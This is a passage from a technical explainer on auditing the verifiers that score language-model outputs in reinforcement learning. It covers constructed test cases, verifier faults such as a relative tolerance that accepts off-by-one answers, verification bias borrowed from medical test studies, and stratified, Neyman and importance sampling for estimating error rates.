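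Some of these rejections may depend on how the surrounding code passes the answer to the verifier. CAMEL-AI, an open-source framework for AI agents, has an option in its mathematics verifier, off by default, that puts LaTeX answers between math delimiters so that they parse properly. When Xin put answers in a box, as many training prompts ask models to do, the string normaliser accepted none of them and math-verify's LaTeX set-up accepted 75.1%. Xin does not count this as a defect, because other code may take the answer out of the box first. Constructed cases should therefore pass through the same code as the training rollouts.

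### A fault that an average hides

Xin also changed integer answers by one. Three of the verifiers rejected all of these wrong answers. The cascade accepted 16.0% of them, but this overall rate doesn't show how it treats any particular answer.

The cause is the numerical comparison, which accepts an answer x for a reference g if the difference is small relative to g:

|x − g| ≤ 0.0001 × |g|

If the answer is off by one, the left side is 1, so the condition holds whenever g is at least 10,000. The cascade therefore accepts 10,001 for 10,000 but rejects 9,000 for 8,999. In the audit, it accepted all 206 off-by-one cases with references of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The average of 16.0% is therefore the share of large references in the test, 206 out of 1,287.

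The same fault might never appear on a set of school problems with small answers, but on a set of counting problems with answers in the millions, the cascade would accept every off-by-one error. For a reference of 1,000,000, it would accept anything within 100. Xin's 95% interval for the average, 14.1% to 18.1%, reflects only the chance variation in how many large references a sample contains.

### Faulty verifiers and strict ones

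In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray constructed whole responses instead of rewriting answers. He used *fuzzing*, which tests a program on many automatically generated inputs that are likely to expose faults. Ray wrote pairs of verifiers for arithmetic, for tool calls in the JSON data format, and for small Python programs. Each pair had a stricter verifier and one with deliberate faults, such as accepting the first number anywhere in the response or treating printed text as proof that a program works.

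Each run generated a new set of cases, and both verifiers in a pair scored all of them. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Task | Incorrect cases per run | Correct cases per run | f, faulty verifier | f, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 80 | 83.2% | 0% |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python programs | 100 | 0 | 55.7% | 0% |

The high rates were to be expected, because Ray generated the cases to trigger the faults. For tool calls and programs there were no correct cases, so a verifier that rejected everything would have matched the strict one. Ray cautions that a rate of zero applies only to the generated cases and doesn't mean that the strict verifier will make no errors in use. (How many error-free cases it takes to rule out a given error rate is a separate, statistical question.)

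The comparison is more useful for finding which errors each repair removes. The first arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 incorrect cases. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest.

Ray also ran math-verify, an existing program, on 100 of the cases, made up of 40 correct and 60 incorrect arithmetic responses. It accepted all the correct responses and 10 of the incorrect ones. Those 10 were all the "partial answer" cases, in which the right value appears in the text without the required final-answer marker. Whether accepting them is an error depends on the definition of "correct", since the strict contract requires a marked answer and math-verify doesn't.

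A SymPy-based verifier accepted none of the 60 incorrect responses, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses. It accepted all the correct ones, so those 24 must have been incorrect, which means it checked only 36 incorrect responses. The JSON validator jsonschema also accepted no incorrect responses, but only because it could not parse any of the 80 it received.

### When a rewrite may change the meaning

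Adding a full stop to a numeric answer doesn't change its value, so the answer keeps its label. Verifiers that judge essays, explanations or agent transcripts need richer rewrites, and it is harder to guarantee that these preserve meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a misspelling or paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. Such changes inflate the measured false-negative rate, just as labelling errors do.

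*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write test cases for model judges, which human reviewers could then correct. The cases included paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, changes of layout, and rewrites meant to reverse the correct verdict. The reviewers found nothing to correct on three benchmarks, but on the fourth, which consists of agent transcripts, they edited 14 of the 16 transcripts that the model was supposed to make worse, mainly because safety training had interfered with the model's attempts.

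Without human review, many more cases fail. In *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an AI agent designed tests for each judge from a description of what the judge is meant to score. A test counted as valid if the planned change suited that criterion, the text contained the change, and the expected effect on the score applied to that text. Of the potential cases, 56.8% met all three conditions. When Ludwick and Hsiao generated tests with Dev and colleagues' software but skipped its human review, 60.6% did. A majority of three GPT-5.2 verdicts decided whether each case was valid, so these percentages have an unknown error. Labels for such cases are again judgements, and testers have to check them like any other gold labels.

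### The tester chooses the mix

Even when every label is certain, the overall error rate depends on how many cases of each kind the tester creates. In Xin's audit, math-verify's LaTeX set-up rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Yet whitespace and punctuation made up 93.0% of its failures and sets only 3.8%, because the audit contained 15,704 whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 634 rewritten sets.

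The choice of reference answers matters too. When Xin left out the synthetic answers, the string normaliser's acceptance rate fell from 95.2% to 87.8%, and it dropped from first place to second, just behind the cascade at 88.3%. (Xin describes the order of the verifiers as unchanged.)

A verifier can also fail on real outputs in ways that the tester's constructed cases do not cover. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the 226,000 rejected responses mentioned earlier, using another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. The most common cause of wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. The two studies used different checkers, which may explain some of the contrast, but Xin's equivalent rewrites include no category for answers phrased in words.

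Xin suggests that the constructed false-negative rates are a lower bound on the rates from real outputs, but this doesn't follow, because real outputs may contain few of the rewrites that verifiers wrongly reject. Math-verify's plain-expression set-up also rejected 46.2% of the constructed cases, which is more than the rate near 38% that earlier work found for real outputs.

Constructed errors can be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve language models to review hardware designs written in Verilog. Forty-two of the designs had two buggy versions, one with a real bug from a language model's attempt at the task and one made by changing a single operation in the correct code. The reviewers accepted the version with the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the version with the constructed bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud attributes the difference to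 the fact that a constructed bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug is in code that a model generated to look right. An audit based on the constructed bugs would have estimated f at about a third of its value for the real ones.

Ray's experiments show how much searching for failures can raise the measured rate. In a test with reworded arithmetic cases, 51.3% of the cases were accepted by the faulty verifier and rejected by the strict one. The fuzzer kept those cases and altered them further, and after one round the figure rose to 100%, although neither verifier had changed. A search for the worst outputs can be valuable, but its success rate depends on the search as well as the verifier.

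Constructed cases are therefore best for finding faults and checking that each repair has fixed them. They may also help to rank verifiers. Ludwick and Hsiao compared eleven judge models on whether they could tell if summaries were faithful to their sources. The ranking from constructed cases closely matched the ranking from human labels (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a ranking doesn't measure how often a judge will be wrong on a policy's outputs.

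### Reweighting the rates

To estimate how often the verifier is wrong, a developer can put the error rates from constructed cases into the previous section's weighted average, with weights taken from real rollouts.

The table below applies Xin's rejection rates for math-verify's LaTeX set-up to two invented policies. Policy A usually writes its answers cleanly, while Policy B often adds a full stop or a line break. "Everything else" includes answers identical to the reference, which we assume the verifier accepts.

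| Kind of correct output | Rejected | Share in Xin's audit | Share, policy A | Share, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5% | 60% |
| Different delimiters | 18.7% | 3.4% | 2% | 2% |
| Sets | 37.5% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Everything else | 0.0% | 44.3% | 92% | 37% |
| **Overall m** | | **20.1%** | **2.6%** | **23.1%** |

For policy A, the calculation is 0.05 × 37.2% + 0.02 × 18.7% + 0.01 × 37.5%, which gives 2.6%. The verifier is the same in all three columns, but it rejects almost nine times as large a share of policy B's correct answers as of policy A's.

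The method assumes that the verifier rejects real and constructed outputs in a category equally often, which is doubtful for broad categories. The 37.2% is an average over several rewrites, some of which the verifier may always reject and others never. If policy B always adds a full stop and the verifier rejects every answer that ends in one, B's m is about 61%. Splitting the category at 10,000 solves the same problem for the off-by-one fault. Categories should be narrow enough that the verifier gives nearly all their members the same verdict.

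The categories also have to cover everything the policy writes. An answer written in words, for example, has no rate in the table, and counting it as "everything else" would assume that the verifier always accepts it. Outputs that fit no tested category need their own gold labels. So do outputs that combine two unusual features, such as a set followed by a full stop, unless the tester has constructed that combination.

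Finally, the shares must be estimated from all correct outputs, including those the verifier rejected. Whitespace and punctuation variants make up 60% of policy B's correct outputs but only 49% of the correct outputs the verifier accepts, because it rejects these variants more often than other correct outputs. The causes that Xu and colleagues counted can't serve as weights either, because they describe only wrongly rejected answers. A developer therefore still needs a random sample of rollouts with gold labels to estimate the shares, and a new sample when the policy's mix of outputs changes.

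For false positives, the weights are shares of the incorrect outputs. If 5% of a policy's incorrect answers are off by one, and a tenth of those belong to problems with reference answers of 10,000 or more, the cascade's fault adds 0.5 percentage points to f. Using the audit's average of 16.0% instead of a tenth would give 0.8 points. The other 95% contain whatever other mistakes the policy makes, which are much harder to list in advance than the ways of writing a correct answer.

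## Why must both accepted and rejected outputs be sampled?

A simple random sample of rollouts gives unbiased estimates of a verifier's error rates, but it can use labels inefficiently. If the verifier accepts 5% of a policy's outputs, a random sample of 177 contains about nine accepted ones, which is too few to measure precision. If the developer labels only accepted outputs, precision is easy to measure, but the developer learns nothing about correct outputs that the verifier rejected.

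Treating accepted and rejected outputs as two *strata* solves this problem. Strata are subgroups that the developer samples separately and then weights by their share of the whole. Dividing the outputs this way requires no extra work, because the training code already produces a verdict for every rollout.

### From two samples to recall and f

The developer draws one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones, mixes them, and gives them to labellers who don't see the verdicts. The share of correct outputs in the accepted sample estimates the precision P. The share of correct outputs in the rejected sample estimates the false-omission rate, written O here. The acceptance rate a comes from the training logs. Together, the three numbers fill in all four cells of the table of verdicts against truth:

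| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | aP | a(1 − P) |
| Rejected | (1 − a)O | (1 − a)(1 − O) |

The "Correct" column adds up to the policy's true accuracy, and the two error rates follow from it:

θ = aP + (1 − a)O

recall = aP / θ, and m = 1 − recall

f = a(1 − P) / (1 − θ)

Equivalently, each label can be weighted by the number of outputs it represents. If a run produced 9,500 rejected outputs and labellers judged 95 of them, each of those labels counts for 100 outputs. The same principle applies to finer strata and unequal sampling probabilities, which a later section covers.

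### One set of labels, three acceptance rates

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. A textbook example is the theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded. Without the word "closed", the statement is false, and the function 1/x between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. The model has to write such a counterexample as a line of Python. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each statement to check whether the remaining conditions hold and the conclusion fails.

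To audit these programs, one of the authors judged 177 of the trained models' outputs independently of the verifier. Of the 101 accepted outputs, 99 were valid, so P is 98.0%. Of the 76 rejected outputs, 2 were valid, so O is 2.6%. The table shows what these labels imply at three acceptance rates: 30%, the share of test problems on which the base model passed the verifier; 50%, the share for the best trained models; and a hypothetical 5%.

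| | a = 50% | a = 30% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy θ | 50.3% | 31.2% | 7.4% |
| Recall | 97.4% | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| f | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Youden's J | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.4% |

Recall drops by almost a third between the 50% and 5% columns because the verifier rejects a much larger share of outputs. At a = 5%, it rejects 19 outputs for every one it accepts, so even a small share of correct outputs among the rejected ones adds up to half as many as it accepted.

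Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is 2/101, or 1 minus precision. At a = 50%, f is also about 2.0%, but at a = 5% it is about a twentieth of that. They also report that 97.7% of the verifier's decisions were right. This accuracy is for the audit's sample, in which 57% of the outputs were accepted, whereas the audited types of model passed between 34% and 49% of the test problems on average. The verifier's accepted and rejected verdicts were almost equally reliable, so reweighting barely changes the accuracy, and the accuracy does not reflect the fall in recall.

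The acceptance rate must come from the same population of outputs as the labels. P and O change with the policy, as the first section showed, so an audit from one stage of training can't be combined with the acceptance rate from another.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A patient whose exercise stress test suggests heart disease will probably have coronary angiography, an invasive examination that shows whether the disease is present. A patient with a normal result usually won't. If researchers calculate the stress test's accuracy only from patients who had angiography, they count nearly all the cases the test detected but few of those it missed.

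This is called *verification bias*, after a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also worked out a correction. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had a verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The test detects 80 of the 100, so its *sensitivity* (recall) is 80%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its *specificity* (1 − f) is 90%. Doctors then examine everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative. The people examined include 80 detected cases and 2 missed ones, so sensitivity appears to be 98%. Specificity appears to be 47%, because doctors never examined most of the healthy people who tested negative.

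Precision and the false-omission rate are still correct in this sample, since each uses only people with the same test result. The Begg and Greenes correction, which is the two-strata estimate given above, therefore starts from these two rates and weights them by how many people tested positive and negative.

In a study of 487 patients with chest pain that Alonzo describes, doctors performed angiography on 62.5% of those with a positive stress echocardiogram and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the examined patients, sensitivity was 74.1% and specificity was 65.0%. Correcting for the unexamined patients lowered sensitivity to 24.0% and raised specificity to 94.4%. The two uncorrected values could not both have been right, whatever the condition of the unexamined patients, because a sensitivity as high as 74.1% would have meant a specificity above 90%.

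The correction assumes that only the test result influenced which patients were examined. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that precision and the false-omission rate are affected if other information about the patient also influenced the choice. For a verifier, this would happen if labellers picked rejected outputs that looked promising. Those outputs are more likely to be correct than the average rejected output, so O would be too high and recall too low. A random number generator should therefore choose the outputs within each stratum.

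### What a one-sided audit leaves open

In the extreme case, labellers see outputs from only one stratum. If they see only accepted outputs, a naive calculation gives a recall of 100%, because every correct output in the sample was accepted. It also gives an f of 100%, because every incorrect output in the sample was accepted too. Both figures result from the sampling and don't measure the verifier's accuracy.

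The logs still narrow the possibilities somewhat. If only accepted outputs are labelled, P and a are known, but O could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If only rejected outputs are labelled, P could be anywhere in that range. The ranges below come from putting 0% and 100% into the formulas, again using the results of the counterexample audit.

| Outputs labelled | Recall, a = 50% | f, a = 50% | Recall, a = 5% | f, a = 5% |
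|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only | 49.5–100% | 1.9–100% | 4.9–100% | 0.1–100% |
| Rejected only | 0–97.4% | 0–50.7% | 0–66.7% | 0–5.1% |
| Both | 97.4% | 2.0% | 66.2% | 0.1% |

More labels from the same stratum won't shrink these ranges much, because the uncertainty comes from the other stratum. Outside knowledge usually helps, since few people would believe that all the outputs a verifier rejects are correct. But using it means assuming something about the verifier's errors, which the audit was meant to estimate.

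The one exception in the table is a verifier that accepts only 5% of outputs. Its f cannot be much above 5%, even if every accepted output is wrong. Its precision is still unknown, though, and the rewards could all be going to incorrect outputs.

### A few labels can decide recall

Sampling both accepted and rejected outputs removes the bias, but the estimate of recall may still be very uncertain. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a screening programme where 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. If 2 of those 40 have the disease, the corrected sensitivity (recall) is 77%, and if only 1 does, it is 87%. A single result can shift the estimate by ten points because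 each biopsy in the normal group represents ten patients.

If the sample contains no missed cases, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a human papillomavirus test because its sample had no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

The recall of the counterexample verifier depends on two rejected outputs, and both are debatable. In one, the model wrote "Matrix" because the prompt's instructions used that short form, but the verifier required "sympy.Matrix". In the other, the statement was still true after the condition was removed, so the model correctly answered that no counterexample exists, but the verifier required one. Zouak and colleagues reasonably attribute neither case to the verifier program, but the policy lost a reward for a correct output in both.

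The auditor also found several other rejected outputs where only the Python was wrong and the mathematics was right, and counted them as correct rejections. Whether they should count as correct depends on what the task is meant to teach. The table shows how much this choice matters.

| Correct outputs among the 76 rejected | Recall, a = 50% | Recall, a = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 79.7% |
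| 2 (as reported) | 97.4% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 43.9% |

At an acceptance rate of 50%, the verifier has high recall for any of these counts. At 5%, the audit can't distinguish good recall from poor. A later section covers how wide the confidence interval is and how many labels would narrow it. The paper acknowledges that 177 decisions bound the error rate only coarsely and that one person did the labelling.

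The two wrongly accepted outputs are harder to excuse. The verifier's main job is to check that the conclusion fails, yet it accepted one output in which the conclusion still held. That error is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no case was traced to an incorrect verifier program.

### The 38.5% figure

The finding mentioned earlier, that 38.5% of rejected responses were correct, comes from an audit of only rejected responses. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, producing about a million responses. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a marked final answer and that the rule-based Prime Verifier had rejected.

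Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected response with the reference answer. A response counted as correct only if both models judged it correct, and 87,000 responses (38.5%) did. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They didn't measure how many correct responses the two models missed, so the true share may well be higher than 38.5%.

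To convert this false-omission rate to m, we have to divide the 87,000 by the number of all correct responses, including those that Prime Verifier accepted. The audit did not cover accepted responses, but we can roughly estimate m from the size of the collection. If the other 774,000 responses were all accepted and correct, m would be 87,000 / 861,000, or about 10%. If 100,000 of them had no marked answer and were wrong, and 95% of the rest were accepted and correct, m would be about 12%.

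Reading 38.5% as m gives an impossible result. The 774,000 accepted correct responses would be only 61.5% of all correct responses, so the model would have given about 1.26 million correct responses out of a million. The two rates are equal only if the number of correct responses the verifier accepted equals the number of incorrect responses it rejected, which here is 139,000.

The confusion is understandable, because Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that over 38% of "model-generated responses suffer from false negatives" without saying that these were rejected responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the figure correctly in the text, but the caption of its overview diagram presents it as the rate of false negatives. Gupta and Joshi correctly report it as a share of rejected responses.

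For this verifier, m can also be well above 10%. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems from the same collection, wrongly rejected outputs made up about 20% of all rollouts on average. Because the denominator here is all rollouts, this figure equals θm, so m must have been at least 20%. With a true accuracy of 60%, it would have been 33%.

### When labelling only rejected outputs is enough

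An audit that samples only rejected outputs can estimate m if there is good evidence that nearly all accepted outputs are correct. Cai and colleagues track m this way during training. They have a small language model recheck a random fraction q of the rejected outputs, divide the number it judges correct by q, and treat every accepted output as correct.

Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 rollouts. The second model rechecks 40 of the 400 rejected ones (q = 10%) and judges 6 to be correct, which scales up to an estimated 60 false negatives among all the rejected outputs. If all 600 accepted outputs are assumed correct, the estimate of m is 60 / 660, or 9.1%. If only 80% of them are correct, it is 60 / 540, or 11.1%.

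The shortcut is reasonable for rule-based mathematics checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers, and Cai and colleagues restrict it to that case. For most model-based verifiers, it would underestimate m. It also can't detect false positives, because it assumes that f is zero. The second model's mistakes also affect the estimate, and they matter most when few of the rejected outputs are correct.

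### What the training run has to record

Labellers can judge old outputs months later, but only if the training run has saved the outputs and the counts needed to weight them. It should keep:

- the number of outputs that the verifier accepted, rejected or failed to judge, for each training step and each prompt
- the outputs themselves, or a random subset together with the probability of being saved
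- the verifier's verdict, separately from the final reward
- the version and settings of the verifier, and the checkpoint of the policy
- for each labelled output, its stratum and its chance of having been selected

The counts have to include outputs that the training algorithm discards. Some versions of GRPO drop every group in which all rollouts received the same reward. If the verifier accepts 5% of outputs, independently of one another, then 66% of groups of eight contain no accepted output. The acceptance rate in the remaining groups would be about 15%. Using that rate with the labels from the counterexample audit would raise the estimated recall from 66% to 87%.

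Average reward cannot replace the verdicts either. In one set-up that Zouak and colleagues tested, the policy earned partial credit for each condition it satisfied and lost points for giving up. In another, it earned the full reward whenever the conclusion failed, even if the counterexample violated one of the remaining conditions. On the test problems, 59% of the outputs of a model trained this way passed the check on the conclusion, but only 50% passed every check. Before drawing the samples, an auditor has to know whether "accepted" means passing the check on the conclusion or passing every check, and must use the matching acceptance rate.

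Zouak and colleagues' evaluation code stores the full text of each test output, the extracted answer, the verdict and a label for the verdict's reason, such as an answer that could not be parsed. If the same fields were saved during training, an auditor could separate wrong answers from answers in the wrong format without rerunning the verifier.

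## How can a small labelling budget be directed at likely errors?

Most labels in a random sample go to outputs that the verifier judged correctly, even if the sample is drawn only from accepted outputs or only from rejected ones. If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, labelling 1,000 of them at random will find about 20 errors. An auditor who has some idea where the errors are can get a more precise estimate from 1,000 labels, provided that the calculation accounts for how the outputs were chosen.

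### Strata beyond the verdict

An auditor can form strata from any property that is available for every output without a gold label. Four are easy to obtain:

- **Task type.** One of the verifiers described earlier had a recall of 93% in physics and 54% in mathematics.
- **Verifier confidence.** Many model-based verifiers produce a score as well as a verdict, and verdicts near the threshold are more likely to be wrong.
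- **Disagreement with a second verifier.** When two verifiers give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them has made a mistake.
- **Output length.** Very long outputs are more likely to hit a limit or to end without a clear answer.

Strata help when their error rates differ. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) describes the ideal case, in which a classifier is always right in some strata and always wrong in the others. One label from each stratum would then give the exact error rate. The paper studies ordinary classifiers, but its results also apply to a verifier, which is a classifier with two classes.

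A poor choice of strata does not bias the estimate. If stratum h contains a share Wₕ of the outputs and a share eₕ of those are wrong, the overall error rate is again a weighted average:

e = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + …

A random sample from each stratum estimates its eₕ correctly on average, so the weighted sum is also correct on average. This is true even if the auditor groups the outputs by their first letter, though the labels would then be no more informative than those from a simple random sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, make the same point about strata based on a classifier's scores. A bad classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because people still decide every label. The auditor has to define the strata before seeing the gold labels and label some outputs from each one.

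### Proportional and Neyman allocation

The next decision is how many labels nₕ each stratum should get. A single label from stratum h, scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has the standard deviation Sₕ = √(eₕ(1 − eₕ)). If the strata are large, the variance of the overall estimate is

variance = W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂ + …

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the outputs, so nₕ = nWₕ, where n is the total number of labels. Compared with a simple random sample, this lowers the variance by

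(1/n) × [W₁(e₁ − e)² + W₂(e₂ − e)² + …]

The reduction is never negative, and it is zero when all strata have the same error rate.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by Wₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)), or roughly (WₕSₕ/nₕ)². If this amount were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would improve the estimate. At the optimum the amounts are therefore equal, which means that nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ:

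nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)

The variance is then (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)²/n. Larger strata get more labels, and so do strata where labels are harder to predict.

Suppose a second verifier flags 5% of the accepted outputs, and 30% of the flagged outputs and 0.5% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 2%. WₕSₕ is 0.05 × 0.458 = 0.023 for the flagged outputs and 0.95 × 0.071 = 0.067 for the rest, so about a quarter of the labels should go to the flagged outputs. The table compares several ways of dividing 1,000 labels.

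| Allocation | Flagged | Not flagged | Standard error (percentage points) | Variance relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 950 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Proportional | 50 | 950 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Neyman | 255 | 745 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Almost all on flagged outputs | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | 4.7 |

With Neyman allocation, the variance is about 2.4 times smaller than with a simple random sample, so 1,000 labels estimate the error rate as precisely as about 2,400 randomly sampled ones. Putting almost all the labels on flagged outputs would find the most errors but give the worst estimate of the error rate.

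About three quarters of the variance under Neyman allocation comes from the unflagged outputs, although they contain only a quarter of the errors. If the flags had caught every error, the variance would have been about 32 times smaller than with random sampling. The gain therefore depends mostly on how many errors the flags miss.

If the flags were useless, so that both groups had the same error rate, proportional allocation would be as precise as random sampling. Giving a quarter of the labels to the flagged 5% would then increase the variance by 22%, though the estimate would remain unbiased.

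### When the error rates are unknown

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Auditors usually label a small pilot sample from each stratum, estimate Sₕ, and use the estimates to allocate the remaining labels. Kumar and Raj also tested a version that updates the estimates after every small batch of labels. It lowered the variance by a further 5–18% in some cases and made the size of the pilot less important.

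Pilots are risky when errors are rare. In the example, a pilot of 50 unflagged outputs has a 78% chance of containing no errors. The estimated Sₕ is then zero, so under the rule every remaining label goes to the flagged outputs. The final estimate would be about 1.5% instead of 2%, because the error rate among unflagged outputs is taken to be zero. This bias arises because whether a stratum gets more labels depends on the labels seen so far.

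When planning the allocation, Wei and colleagues avoid an estimated error rate of zero by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary non-error to each pilot. For the unflagged outputs, this turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52. If the flagged pilot found the expected 15 errors in 50, about 15% of the labels would go to flagged outputs instead of the ideal 25%. The variance would still be about 2.2 times smaller than under random sampling, so the allocation doesn't have to be exact.

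Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, handle the same problem by adding a safety margin to each stratum's estimated variance. The margin shrinks as labels accumulate, so a stratum with few labels keeps receiving more even if none of them has revealed an error. They prove that, with k strata and n labels, not knowing the error rates in advance adds variance of order k log(n)/n² at most. The variance falls only as 1/n, so this extra variance becomes negligible by comparison with enough labels.

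Adding strata can waste labels, because each stratum needs its own pilot sample. Wei and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million online comments with a keyword filter that removed only a third of the toxic ones. To estimate the filter's recall, they needed its false-omission rate, the share of the remaining comments that were toxic (4.1%). They grouped these comments by a language model's toxicity score. The best combination of strata and allocation halved the number of labels needed, while the worst was no better than random sampling. With too many strata, the pilots used too many labels in strata that needed few.

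### Importance sampling

Strata treat all their members alike. *Importance sampling* gives each output i its own probability πᵢ of receiving a label, which can depend on any number of signals. As in the two-strata design, each label then counts for the number of outputs it represents, which here is 1/πᵢ. With N outputs in total, and zᵢ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

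(1/N) × (sum of zᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled outputs)

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each selected error by one divided by its probability of selection. An error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors when it is selected and as none otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has a known probability of selection above zero.

Giving some outputs a very small probability of being labelled can make the variance of the estimate very large. Suppose the example has 100,000 accepted outputs, and the auditor labels 950 of the 5,000 flagged ones and 50 of the 95,000 others. Each flagged label has a weight of about 5, and each unflagged label has a weight of 1,900. If the 50 unflagged labels contain no error, the estimate is about 1.5%. Each error among them adds 1.9 percentage points, so one error raises the estimate to 3.4% and two raise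 it to 5.3%. The estimates average to the correct 2% over many audits, but a single audit is unlikely to come close to it.

When the unflagged sample contains no errors, which happens 78% of the time, its estimated variance is zero, and the usual 95% confidence interval is too narrow. It typically runs from about 1.35% to 1.65% and misses the true rate. Because the interval does not reveal this problem, an auditor should also report the largest weight and how many labels came from unflagged outputs.

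The best way to estimate the share of wrong outputs is to select each output for labelling with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being wrong. An output with a 30% chance of being wrong is then selected about eight times as often as one with a 0.5% chance, although it is 60 times as likely to be wrong.

A common safeguard is to mix in some uniform sampling. If an auditor draws 10% of the labels uniformly and the rest from the targeted distribution, every output keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. This limits each label's weight to ten times what it would be under uniform sampling, however wrong the predictions are.

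### Precision and recall as ratios

When weighted labels come from both accepted and rejected outputs, precision and recall can be estimated by replacing the counts in their usual formulas with sums of weights. These estimators are called *self-normalised* because the denominator also comes from the weighted sample. Suppose the sample contains 200 correct and 10 incorrect accepted outputs, each with a weight of 20, and 5 correct rejected outputs, each with a weight of 100. Precision is 4,000/4,200, or 95%, and recall is 4,000/4,500, or 89%. Without the weights, verification bias would make recall look like 98%. Because each estimator is a ratio of two estimates, it has a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

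The best sampling probabilities depend on which ratio the auditor wants. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer studied this in *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (2010). An F-measure is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, with each of the two as a special case. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, give the optimal probabilities. For recall, they are proportional to

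- recall × √c for a rejected output
- (1 − recall) × √c for an accepted output

where c is the chance that the output is correct. If recall is 90%, a rejected output should have nine times the probability of an accepted output that is equally likely to be correct. For precision, rejected outputs get a probability of zero, and among the accepted ones, the probability is highest for those that are likely to be wrong.

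The formula depends on recall and c, which are both unknown, so Marchant and Rubinstein estimate them during labelling. Their algorithm, OASIS, was designed for programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It groups record pairs by the program's similarity score and uses the scores as initial estimates of c in each group. After every label, it updates the estimates and the sampling probabilities. Because the optimal formula can give some pairs a sampling probability of zero, OASIS mixes in uniform sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimates then converge to the true values.

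One sampling method reportedly needed up to 83% fewer labels than others to reach the same accuracy. That result comes from data with about 3,000 non-matching pairs for every match, where a random sample of 1,000 pairs would often contain no matches. Correct outputs are rarely that scarce in training, so the saving in a verifier audit should be smaller.

### Active testing and its results

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed a more general adaptive method. A *surrogate model* predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each unlabelled item, and items with larger predicted errors get a higher probability of being labelled next. The surrogate can learn from each new label. Since no item is labelled twice, the pool shrinks and the simple inverse weight needs adjusting. If the auditor will label M of N items and the m-th choice had probability Q, its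 weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1)

Under uniform sampling, Q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. Every weight is also 1 if the auditor labels the whole pool, because nothing is left to correct.

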